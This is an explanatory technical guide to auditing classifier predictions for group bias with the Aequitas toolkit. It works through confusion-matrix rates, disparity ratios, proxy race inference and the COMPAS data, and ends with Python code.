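# Auditing a model's predictions for group bias with Aequitas: what such audits detect and what they miss

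## What an audit of predictions compares, and what Aequitas is

Aequitas is an open-source toolkit for checking whether a predictive model's selections and mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. It takes a table with one row per person, recording what the model predicted, what actually happened, and which groups the person belongs to (by race, sex, age and so on). For each group, it calculates rates, such as the share of members the model selected, and the ratio of each rate to the same rate in a chosen reference group. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) wrote that such checks were not then standard practice, and presented the toolkit as a way to make them a routine step before anyone puts a model to use.

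### From a score to a decision

A scoring model takes what is on record about a person and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that represents the risk of some outcome, such as a re-arrest, a missed appointment or a loan default. An organisation then acts on scores at or above a threshold. In the public-policy work for which Saleiro and colleagues built Aequitas, the budget usually determines that threshold. A department can afford to deal with a fixed number of people, *k*, so it ranks everybody by score and takes the top *k*, often with a human expert reviewing the list. If S is a person's score and s_k is the score of the person in *k*th place, the decision Ŷ is 1 when S ≥ s_k and 0 otherwise. The resulting action may help the person (housing assistance, for example) or hurt them (an inspection that ends in a fine). The outcome label Y, observed later, is 1 if the predicted event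 happened and 0 if it did not.

Every rate in this section is one count divided by another, and to do the counting an auditor needs to know only Ŷ, Y and the group for each person. The calculation doesn't use the model's type, its internal weights or the hundreds of facts it may have used. The audit is therefore post-hoc, meaning that it checks outputs without access to the model's inner workings. This is convenient because companies often treat those workings as trade secrets, as Poland (2022) points out in *The Right Tool for the Job*.

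The group label need not be among the model's inputs either. Saleiro and colleagues distinguish fairness of treatment, which holds when a model makes no explicit use of a sensitive attribute, from fairness of impact, which concerns only the model's predictions. Aequitas measures impact. A model that doesn't use race as an input can still flag one race twice as often as another, because postcodes and arrest histories carry a good deal of information about race. An audit can detect this disparity from the counts, but someone has to examine the model or the data to find out why it occurs.

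Part of the audit doesn't require outcomes. *Welcome to Aequitas*, the documentation from Data Science for Social Good, which hosts the code, separates two kinds of bias. One is in how an organisation distributes its interventions across groups, and an auditor can measure it with only each person's group and the list of people selected. The other is in the system's mistakes. To measure that, the auditor also needs the actual outcome for everybody in the population, including those the model did not select. These outcomes can be hard to get; a lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

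### The four cells and the rates built on them

Suppose a clinic wants to telephone patients who are likely to miss their next appointment. For the first month it runs the model without making any calls, so that the calls cannot change who turns up. The model scores 100 patients and flags the 25 with the highest scores. These are the (invented) results:

| | Missed the appointment (Y = 1) | Kept the appointment (Y = 0) | Total |
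|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
| Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. "Positive" carries no praise here: a positive prediction is a flag, and a positive outcome is the event that the model was meant to predict, however unwelcome. The model was right about 85 patients, which sounds respectable until one notices that a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 80. Overall accuracy also lumps together two mistakes with quite different consequences, a needless phone call and a missed appointment that a call might have prevented. So an audit works with narrower rates:

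| Rate | Counted among | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence in Aequitas) | all 100 patients | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Selection rate (predicted prevalence, PPrev) | all 100 patients | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | the 80 who kept the appointment | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | the 20 who missed it | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | the 25 flagged | 10 / 25 | 40% |
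| False omission rate (FOR) | the 75 not flagged | 5 / 75 | 6.7% |

The FPR and the FDR are easy to mix up because both count the same ten patients and differ only in the denominator. The FPR matters to a reliable patient who wonders how likely the model is to flag people like them, and here it is one in eight. The receptionist who will make the calls cares more about the FDR, because four calls in ten would go to somebody who was coming anyway. The FNR and the FOR also share a count, that of the five patients the model missed, who are a quarter of all those who failed to turn up (the FNR) but one in fifteen of those the model didn't flag (the FOR).

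All of these rates except the base rate depend on both the model and its threshold. If the clinic could make 40 calls and lowered the threshold to match, the FNR would fall or stay the same and the FPR would rise or stay the same, even though the model had not changed.

An audit for group bias computes this matrix for each group and compares the results. Suppose the 100 patients above are group A, and group B is another 100 patients, 60 of whom miss their appointments. The model flags 45 of those 60, along with 5 of the 40 who turn up. The FNR in group B is 15 / 60, or 25%, and the FPR is 5 / 40, or 12.5%, exactly as in group A. But the FDR is 5 / 50, or 10%, against 40% in group A, and the FOR is 15 / 50, or 30%, against 6.7%. The groups have the same FNR and FPR but very different FDR and FOR because their base rates differ. An auditor who reports only one pair of rates therefore leaves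 out half of the comparison, and which pair matters depends on what a flag leads to.

Aequitas also computes a rate from both groups together, the predicted positive rate (PPR), which is the share of all selected people who belong to a given group. The model flagged 75 patients, 25 of them from group A, so group A's PPR is 33%. PPR depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on how often the model flags their members. If group B had 1,000 patients and the same rates, the model would flag 500 of them, and group A's PPR would drop to under 5% without any change for its members.

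The name "predicted positive rate" (PPR) is confusing because it sounds like the selection rate. Saleiro and colleagues also use "statistical parity" for equal PPRs and "impact parity" for equal selection rates, but elsewhere "statistical parity" commonly means equal selection rates. In the worked example in *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024), statistical parity holds when men and women have the same probability of admission to a university. Anybody comparing an Aequitas report with one from another tool therefore needs to check the formulas, because the same label can refer to different measures.

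### Where Aequitas came from

The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in May 2018. Software for measuring bias already existed, but its developers, Saleiro and colleagues, thought much of it was ad-hoc code that implemented definitions from the research literature and gave decision-makers little help. They designed Aequitas for two kinds of user. Data scientists would audit candidate models while building a system, to compare them before choosing one. Policymakers would audit the finished system before accepting it, and again at intervals to check whether it had become less fair. Aequitas was therefore available as a Python library, a command-line tool, and a web application for people who do not program. By the time of their paper, about 1,300 people had used the web application. The main obstacle the developers had met was getting data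 scientists and policymakers to work together for any length of time.

Poland warns that Aequitas requires users to upload their data, and advises anyone worried about leaks to choose another tool. That worry is reasonable for the web application, but the Python library and command-line tool run on the auditor's own computer.

In their first audits, which covered models for criminal justice, HIV care and policing, Saleiro and colleagues reported that many of the models were biased, but that in most cases the practices policymakers were already using were "much more biased". The models tended to be more accurate than those practices, and either equally biased or less so. An audit of the model alone cannot support this comparison, because the rule of thumb or clinician's judgement that the model would replace has to be assessed with the same matrix. The makers of Aequitas had also worked on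 the models they audited.

*Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, the University of Porto and Carnegie Mellon University, kept the toolkit's audit and added a pipeline for training and comparing models. The pipeline includes mitigation methods that try to shrink a disparity once an audit has found one. The expanded toolkit became version 1.0.0, which Snyk's package-health page, *aequitas*, dates to 30 January 2024.

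The toolkit has changed little since, though people still use it. DSSG's *Aequitas*, its page on the main public index of Python packages, still offered version 1.0.0 in May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aequitas*, a page of repository statistics from 2025, listed about 23,800 downloads a month, 53 open issues and a last code change about a year earlier. A copy of DSSG's project list gives a later update, on 3 February 2026, and 43 open issues. The slow development hardly matters for the rates, because their formulas are fixed and an auditor can check them by hand. It matters more when someone installs the toolkit alongside newer software. An auditor who plans to repeat an audit should record which version produced the first one.

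The licence has also changed. University of Chicago's *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit*, an early release notice, directed commercial users to the university for a separate licence. The current package has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The early notice also advised all users "not to rely exclusively on the Program for any reason", which is still sound advice.

### How it compares with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360

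Two other open-source toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, do some of the same work as Aequitas. Poland counted more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 mitigation algorithms in AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits combine measurement with mitigation, whereas Aequitas began as an audit tool with an emphasis on guidance for policy users and added mitigation only in 2024. By Jesus and colleagues' own comparison, Aequitas handles only yes-or-no predictions, while the other two also handle models that predict a quantity.

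The three tools share some gaps. *seeBias* (2025), which introduces a rival tool, notes that AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn do not directly check calibration, meaning whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance in every group. Aequitas's rates cannot show this either, because they are computed from the four cells, after the threshold has turned each score into a yes or a no. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical models before use, lists other things a Fairlearn audit omits, including how sensitive a model is to a shift in the threshold or to small changes in its inputs.

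### Other tools called Aequitas

An unrelated software-testing tool, also called Aequitas, appeared in the same year. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) describe it in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*. It needs a model it can run, but no table of outcomes. The tool generates inputs and looks for pairs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as two applicants alike in everything except gender. If the model's outputs for the pair differ by more than a limit set by the user, the tool records a "discriminatory input". It samples at random until it finds one, then makes small changes to the other attributes, on the hypothesis that more lie nearby. It can then retrain the model on the discriminatory inputs it has found. In tests on six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory, and retraining cut the share of such inputs by up to 94%.

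This is a test of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions, and its result can differ from a group audit's. A model that doesn't use gender as an input passes automatically, because changing the gender in a pair doesn't change the predictions. The same model may still miss far more women than men among those with a positive outcome, which only the group audit would detect.

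Researchers do confuse the two tools. d'Aloisio and colleagues name Aequitas, alongside AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, as one of the most widely adopted toolkits. That description fits the Chicago audit toolkit, but they cite the testing paper. They also list the testing tool as a check on group fairness, although its makers say it tests individual fairness. The first author of the cited Aequitas paper is the quickest way to tell which tool a paper refers to. Saleiro is first author for the audit toolkit and Udeshi for the testing tool.

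A third Aequitas, usually written in capitals, is a project funded by the European Union. According to *Experimentation playground to assess and repair bias on AI* from CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it set out to build a controlled environment in which AI producers can assess and repair bias. CORDIS reports that EU-level guidance on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) has since adopted the project's methods, so a European policy document that mentions AEQUITAS probably refers to this project and not the Chicago toolkit.

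## Preparing the data for an audit

Someone first has to build the table from which Aequitas computes these rates. The toolkit will calculate a disparity from whatever rows the table contains, so mistakes in building it are easy to miss later.

### The input table

Aequitas' *Understanding Input Data* specifies a single table with a `score` column, a `label_value` column that holds the outcome as 0 or 1, and at least one column for a group attribute such as race or sex. Aequitas needs the outcome column only to calculate error rates.

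The table format differs between versions of Aequitas, so a table that works with one may fail with another. In version 1.0, the outcome column is named `label`, and group columns must have the "categorical" type from pandas, Python's usual library for tables. The older functions reject that type and need plain text. They also treat nearly every extra column as a group attribute, apart from a few with reserved names such as `entity_id`, so if a column of appointment dates is left in the table, each date becomes a separate group.

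Attributes such as age or income need to be divided into bands. The web application and command-line tool divide them into quartiles, four bands of equal size. This is convenient but rarely what an auditor wants, and it is safer to choose the bands by hand and use the same ones in later audits. The toolkit's example data come from COMPAS, a commercial score that Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The file has 1,529 defendants under 25, 4,109 aged 25 to 45 and 1,576 over 45. Quartiles would put about 1,800 people in each band, so the youngest band would mix all the under-25s with some 270 older defendants. Quartile boundaries also change with the data, so next year's audit would compare different groups.

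### Who belongs in the table

DSSG asks for data on everybody the organisation considered for the intervention, not only the people it selected. If the auditor in the earlier clinic example kept only the 25 flagged patients in group A, the table would contain only 15 true positives and 10 false positives. The selection rate and the false positive rate (FPR) would both be 100%, since every remaining patient who kept the appointment had been flagged. Only the false discovery rate (FDR) would be correct.

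The rows should also come from assessments made after the model was built. A model is fitted to the outcomes in its training data, so it usually makes fewer mistakes there than on new people. DSSG gives this warning for audits that help to choose between models. It matters most there because the model that has memorised its training data best would look the most accurate for every group.

The data should also include only people scored for the use being audited. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the 2016 investigation that produced the COMPAS data, ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people. It dropped those scored at parole, probation or other stages because the county mainly used the score before trial, leaving 11,757. It then matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, it found wrong matches in 3.75%, plus or minus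 1.8 percentage points. A wrong match gives someone another person's outcome, and the rates computed later will not show the error.

### Where to cut the score

The Aequitas web application accepts only decisions that are already 0 or 1. The Python library also accepts a continuous score, which it can cut at a fixed value (`score`), at the top *k* people (`rank_abs`) or at the top percentage (`rank_pct`). Cuts that flag the same people in one dataset can flag different numbers of people in another. The clinic flagged 75 of its 200 patients. If next month's list has 300, a top-*k* cut still flags 75, a percentage cut flags about 112, and a fixed-value cut flags everyone whose score reaches that value.

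An auditor should use the organisation's own rule for turning scores into decisions, because any other cutoff describes decisions that nobody made. The choice of cutoff can change the result considerably. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 5 to 7 labelled medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as flags because, according to the vendor's guide, both draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores. With that cutoff, black defendants who were not re-arrested were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged as their white counterparts. When ProPublica counted only high scores, they were three times as likely.

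With about 7,200 defendants and only ten possible scores, hundreds of people share each score. A top-*k* cutoff will therefore often fall among people with identical scores, and the order of the rows may determine who is selected. If staff review the model's list and change it, the model's selections and the organisation's actions each need their own column and their own audit.

The auditor should apply the cutoff before any cleaning. If the auditor deletes people whose race is unknown and then takes the top 75, lower-ranked patients replace any who were deleted from the original top 75, and the audit counts some patients as flagged whom the clinic never called.

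### When group membership is missing

Organisations often lack data on race, which is often the attribute an auditor most wants to check. US lenders generally may not collect it for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although mortgages are an exception. Health insurers lack it for most members because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination if they answer (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

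If the data has no race column, the simplest remedy is to ask people their race, making the answer voluntary and assuring them it won't affect the decision. Even when the column exists, the auditor still needs to know who filled it in. ProPublica used the sheriff's office's classifications, which may differ from how the defendants would have described themselves.

Some people will decline to state their group, and dropping them is safe only if they resemble those who answer. In the clinic's group B, the model flagged 50 of 100 patients. If 20 of them decline to give their group, and the model had flagged 15 of those 20, the auditor sees 35 flags among 80 people. The selection rate falls from 50% to about 44%, and the disparity relative to group A's 25% falls from 2 to 1.75. Keeping a "not stated" group doesn't correct the disparity, but it lets readers see how many people declined and what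 the model predicted for them.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined whether missing labels also affect which mitigation method an audit recommends. In four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, a new random seed and freshly sampled rows changed it in 53.8%. The lower rate with hidden labels is somewhat reassuring about the recommendation, but the experiment doesn't show how missing labels affect the measured gaps, because Tomar used the full labels to measure them.

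### Inferring race from names and addresses

When asking is impossible, US auditors often turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and where they live. If r is the group, s the surname and g the place, then

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Census tables supply both ingredients: the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in each place. Suppose 60% of people with some surname are Black and 40% white, and that a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The two products are in the ratio 1.8 to 0.4, so a person with that surname at that address has an 82% probability of being Black.

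The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place are unrelated. Relatives who share a name and live near one another break that assumption. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nevertheless used the method in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. They gave each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters the most probable label and compared it with the race the voter had stated. Of the 433,825 Black voters, 65% were labelled Black and 32% white. The paper gives the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but that figure is the share of voters labelled Black who were Black. Its denominator is the predicted group rather than the actual one, which is also how the FDR differs from the FPR.

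The errors are also not random. According to *STRATA* (2025), which introduces a rival model, earlier research found that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Start with errors that do fall at random. The clinic's model flags 25 of 100 patients in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. Now suppose that one patient in five in each group carries the other group's label, regardless of whether the model flagged them:

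| | Really in A | Really in B | Flagged / total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 80 patients, 20 flagged | 20 patients, 10 flagged | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Labelled B | 20 patients, 5 flagged | 80 patients, 40 flagged | 45 / 100 | 45% |

Each labelled group now contains members of both real groups, so the true gap of 25 points shrinks to 15 and the disparity falls from 2 to 1.5. With true selection rates of 30% and 40%, the same errors would reduce the disparity from 1.33 to 1.19. By default, Aequitas passes any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25, so in this second case the labelling errors alone would turn a fail into a pass.

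Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this for regressions that compare group averages. The figure for each labelled group is an average of the true groups' figures, weighted by each true group's share of the people given that label. If mislabelling moves as many people from one group to another as it moves back, this mixing can only reduce the variation between groups (the proof uses an approximation that is good when groups are large).

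Auditors using BISG have more often overestimated gaps than underestimated them. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain how this happens with an invented lender. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the lender approves all of them. A poor neighbourhood has the numbers reversed, and the lender approves nobody. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everybody by the majority group in their neighbourhood gets 100% and 0%. The measured gap grows to 100 points because the auditor counts 30 approved people from the disadvantaged group as advantaged, and 30 rejected people from the advantaged group as disadvantaged.

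Their theorem covers both cases. Slightly simplified, the error in a labelled group's approval rate is

m × (rate of wrongly included people − rate of correctly included people) − n × (rate of missed members − rate of correctly included people),

where m is the share of the labelled group who don't belong to it and n is the share of the true group whom the label misses. In the invented example, the label misses 30% of the disadvantaged group. Those people had an approval rate of 100%, against 0% for the members it caught, so the group's measured rate is 30 points too low.

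Chen and colleagues also studied a method that assigns no labels and instead counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to one group as 0.7 of a member of that group and 0.3 of a member of the other. In the invented example, this recovers the 40-point gap exactly. They prove that the weighted estimate is right in large samples if race has no further connection with the decision among people with the same name and address, or whatever else the proxy uses. The method understates the gap if the advantaged group does better than its neighbours in the other group, and overstates it if the advantaged group does worse. This is a problem for audits because many auditors are looking for unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours.

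In a test on about 17 million US mortgage applications with known race, where location was the only proxy, hard labels exaggerated the racial gaps in approval, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for a label increased the exaggeration and removed more people from the audit. The share left without a label rose from 6.5% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a reason to prefer a low cut-off, which did better only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

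The North Carolina data show both effects. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average monthly car-insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. With self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums 2.66 dollars higher than white voters. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap to 1.71 dollars, but the inferred labels gave a gap of 3.42 dollars because both the labelling errors and the premiums varied with neighbourhood. These premiums are quotes for a standard driver and can differ by race only through postcode, age and sex, so the link with location is probably stronger here than in most audits. I would not expect the error in other audits to be the same size, or even to go in the same direction.

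### Bounds instead of a single figure

An auditor may have one table with decisions and addresses and another with race and addresses, but no way to match individuals between them. Kallus and colleagues prove that more data of this kind generally cannot establish how approval rates differ by race. Suppose that at some address 40% of applicants were approved and 30% are Black. The tables would look the same whether every Black applicant was approved or none was. If 95% of the applicants were Black, their approval rate would have to lie between about 37% and 42%. The ambiguity disappears only when the proxy, here the address, determines either the group or the outcome for practically everyone, or when the auditor adds an assumption that these tables cannot test.

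Kallus and colleagues therefore compute the whole range of disparities that the data allow. They tested this on 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies for race. Each range comparing one race with the rest contained the true gap but also zero, so the audit could not have established that a gap existed. The data lacked surnames, which BISG requires; BISG would presumably have given narrower ranges. In a second test, on an algorithm for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers were such good proxies that the range for Asian patients excluded zero. This showed that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who needed one.

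Estimating a single figure requires an assumption, and newer work tries to find a more believable one. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) assume that once race and place are known, surname has no further connection with the outcome. This would fail if, for example, a decision-maker reacted to the names themselves. Their method, BIRDiE, allows race to affect the outcome among neighbours, which the weighted method cannot. It substantially outperformed existing estimators on North Carolina voters whose race was known. *ℓBISG* (2026) pairs BIRDiE with probabilities built from lists of names typical of each group, which is useful in countries without census surname tables. One of its tests predicts religious sect in Lebanon.

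Both approaches start from probabilities, as does the working system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), but Aequitas takes one group per person. Given a column of BISG probabilities, its command-line tool would split them into quartiles, as it does with ages. An auditor who has to infer race should therefore compute the rates outside the toolkit and report a range beside any single figure.

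### Outcomes and the follow-up window

An outcome such as re-arrest within two years takes two years to observe, so people still inside that window are not yet positive or negative. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so its two-year file should have contained nobody scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the scoring dates and found 998 such people, all of them re-arrested. ProPublica had kept anyone who had two years of follow-up or had been re-arrested within two years, so people scored after 1 April 2014 were included only if they had been re-arrested.

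Barenstein's correction was to drop all 998:

| Rate | ProPublica's file (7,214 people) | Corrected file (6,216 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False discovery rate | 39% | 48% |
| False omission rate | 31% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The FPR could not change, because it is calculated only from people who were not re-arrested, and the error added only people who were. The false negative rate (FNR) could have changed, but it stayed about the same because the extra people happened to have similar scores to the other re-arrested defendants (62% medium or high, against 63%). The FDR and the false omission rate (FOR) are each calculated from people with both outcomes, so they changed with the base rate.

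ProPublica's main finding, about the FPR and FNR of black and white defendants, still holds after the mistake is corrected. The correction raises the FDR from 37% to 45% for black defendants and from 41% to 51% for white defendants, so the ratio between them stays at about 0.9. An audit that reported only disparities would therefore barely have shown the mistake, but anyone who used the uncorrected file to judge how often a flag is wrong would have underestimated the rate by 8 to 10 points.

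An auditor can avoid this by selecting who enters the table by the date of the decision, never by the outcome. The mistake is easy to make and apparently hard to spot, since Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used the same file in its rebuttal without noticing. The example file that comes with Aequitas also has 7,214 rows and base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Barenstein's corrected figures are 43% and 30%, so people who learn the toolkit from this example are working with the uncorrected data.

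## Computing group rates and disparities: the COMPAS example

Once the table is ready, the audit consists of three arithmetic steps. The Python library has a class (a component that holds the functions for one job) for each step. `Group` computes the rates, `Bias` computes the disparities, and `Fairness` checks whether the disparities are close enough to 1. With only two groups, an auditor can follow all three steps on the COMPAS data with a calculator.

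### ProPublica's counts

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Most defendants answer its questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software uses their answers to compute separate risk scores for recidivism (committing another crime), violence and failure to appear in court. The counts below are for the recidivism score, and a positive prediction is a score of 5 or above (medium or high).

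A positive outcome is a new arrest within two years. ProPublica chose that definition because the vendor's guide describes the score as predicting offences over the same period. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing, or later charges for crimes committed before the person was scored.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
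| True negatives (low score, no new arrest) | 990 | 1,139 | 2,681 |
| False positives (medium or high score, no new arrest) | 805 | 349 | 1,282 |
| False negatives (low score, new arrest) | 532 | 461 | 1,216 |
| True positives (medium or high score, new arrest) | 1,369 | 505 | 2,035 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 | 7,214 |

The last column also includes 1,064 people whom the sheriff's office recorded as Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. The counts predate Barenstein's correction and match those in the toolkit's example file.

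### Step 1: each group's rates

The `Group` class builds a confusion matrix for every group and calculates the rates from it. For the three attributes in the example file, the result has eleven rows: six for race, two for sex and three for age. Each defendant counts toward three rows, one per attribute.

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest (990 + 805), COMPAS had flagged 805, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 805 / 1,795, or 44.8%. For white defendants it is 349 / 1,488, or 23.5%.

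The totals are worth checking before looking at any rate. In DSSG's example run, the command-line tool prints the size of each group and the number of people selected, 3,317, which matches ProPublica's 1,282 false positives plus 2,035 true positives. If the totals differ from the organisation's own records, the auditor has lost or duplicated rows, or set the score threshold in the wrong place.

A group can have more errors than another but a lower error rate. The Aequitas COMPAS walk-through lists African Americans among the groups that the score most often wrongly rates as lower risk. That is true of the counts, with 532 such errors for Black defendants and 461 for white defendants. But Black defendants were also the larger group and had more new arrests, and their false negative rate (FNR) is 28.0%, compared with 47.7% for white defendants.

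### Step 2: each group's disparities

The `Bias` class divides each rate by the same rate in the reference group. For a rate *m*, a group *g* and a reference group *r*,

disparity = m(g) / m(r).

With white defendants as the reference group, the FPR disparity for Black defendants is 44.8 / 23.5, or 1.91. The other rates work the same way:

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Disparity |
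|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (PPrev) | 2,174 / 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 / 2,454 = 34.8% | 1.69 |
| Share of all selected people (PPR) | 2,174 / 3,317 = 65.5% | 854 / 3,317 = 25.7% | 2.55 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% | 1.91 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% | 0.59 |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | 805 / 2,174 = 37.0% | 349 / 854 = 40.9% | 0.91 |
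| False omission rate (FOR) | 532 / 1,522 = 35.0% | 461 / 1,600 = 28.8% | 1.21 |

These ratios are best checked by hand from the counts, because the published percentages are rounded. Dividing ProPublica's rounded false positive rates, 45% and 23%, would give 1.96.

A disparity below 1 can be unfavourable to the group. The FNR disparity of 0.59 means that, among defendants who were later re-arrested, COMPAS gave Black defendants low scores less often than white defendants, and a low score is the better result for the defendant. So the FPR disparity of 1.91 and the FNR disparity of 0.59 both mean that COMPAS flagged Black defendants more readily, whether or not they were later re-arrested. The FDR disparity is close to 1. ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS disputed at length which of these rates matters.

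`Group` reports each group's base rate, but `Bias` doesn't compute a disparity for it. Here the base rate is 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, a ratio of 1.31. An auditor should calculate this ratio separately, because differences in base rates affect how the other disparities are related.

### Step 3: the pass range and the verdicts

The `Fairness` class turns each disparity into a pass or a fail. A disparity passes if

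τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1/τ,

where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1. Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson (2018), in *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness*, set it to 0.8 unless the user supplies another value, which gives a pass range of 0.8 to 1.25. Black defendants therefore pass on the FDR (0.91) and the FOR (1.21), and fail on the other four rates. The FOR passes only narrowly. With τ at 0.85, the upper limit would be about 1.18 and it would fail.

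The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, which has only a lower limit. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, applied that rule to the COMPAS data. They compared Black defendants with all other defendants, whose selection rate is 32.5%, and got a ratio of 1.81, so COMPAS passed. Yuan and Wang point out that the rule was written for decisions such as hiring, where selection is an advantage, while a COMPAS flag is a disadvantage. If a low score counts as the favourable decision, 41.2% of Black defendants and 65.2% of white defendants received it, a ratio of 0.63, and COMPAS fails. Because Aequitas also applies an upper limit, COMPAS fails its selection-rate test whether the auditor codes a high or a low score as selection.

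Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, which documents the web application's reports, defines τ differently, as the permitted departure from equality. There, τ is 20% and the pass range, 1 − τ to 1/(1 − τ), is again 0.8 to 1.25. If someone copies that 0.2 into the Python library, the pass range becomes 0.2 to 5, and every disparity in the table above passes.

#### From one ratio to a verdict on the model

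`Fairness` then combines the passes and fails, first within each group:

| Combined verdict | Passes only if the group passes on |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised Fairness | PPR and selection rate |
| Type I Parity | FDR and FPR |
| Type II Parity | FOR and FNR |
| Supervised Fairness | Type I Parity and Type II Parity |

"Unsupervised" here means the calculation needs no outcome labels. For Black defendants, the predictions pass on the FDR but fail on the FPR, so they fail Type I Parity. They also fail Type II Parity because of the FNR, and therefore fail Supervised Fairness.

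Next, the class combines the group results for each attribute, so if one racial group fails a measure, race fails it too. Finally, it combines the attribute results into a verdict on the model, which fails if any attribute fails either Supervised or Unsupervised Fairness. The failure on the FPR for Black defendants is therefore enough for COMPAS to fail, whatever the results for sex and age.

This test is demanding because all 48 ratios have to fall within the pass range. The example file has eleven groups, and the eight that aren't reference groups have six ratios each. In the Aequitas walk-through, Hispanic defendants were the only group, apart from the reference groups, to pass Supervised Fairness. A "fail" for the whole model gives very little information by itself, so an auditor needs to go back to the ratios to find out which groups and rates produced it.

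The verdict can also depend on whether the auditor compares a rate or its complement. Eight of the ten measures that `Fairness` supports form four such pairs. For instance, the FNR and the true positive rate (TPR) always add up to 100%. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that picked 150 people for help to keep them from returning to jail. Its FOR was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a disparity of 1.6, which clearly fails. The complement of the FOR is the negative predictive value, the share of people not selected who did not return to jail. It was 94.4% and 96.5%, a disparity of 0.98, which passes even though both comparisons use the same people and the same mistakes. When errors are rare, a ratio of error rates is much more sensitive than a ratio of success rates, so an audit report should state which one it used.

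### The same audit in code

With the older classes, the three steps take a handful of lines:

```python
from aequitas.fairness import Fairness
from aequitas.bias import Bias
from aequitas.group import Group

rates, _ = Group().get_crosstabs(df)
disparities = Bias().get_disparity_predefined_groups(
    rates, original_df=df,
    ref_groups_dict={"race": "Caucasian", "sex": "Male",
                     "age_cat": "25 - 45"})

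f = Fairness()
by_group = f.get_group_value_fairness(disparities)
by_attribute = f.get_group_attribute_fairness(by_group)
overall = f.get_overall_fairness(by_attribute)
```

Each class adds columns to the table it receives, so `by_group` holds the counts, rates, disparities and verdicts. By default, `Bias` also runs significance tests on the differences.

Version 1.0 has a single `Audit` class that does the work of the separate steps. Jesus and colleagues give the basic calls, and the first lines here put the example file into the format that the newer class expects:

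```python
import pandas as pd
from aequitas import Audit

df = pd.read_csv("compas_for_aequitas.csv")
df = df.rename(columns={"label_value": "label"})
groups = ["race", "sex", "age_cat"]
df = df[["score", "label"] + groups]
df[groups] = df[groups].astype("category")

audit = Audit(df)
audit.performance()   # performance metrics
audit.audit()         # fairness metrics
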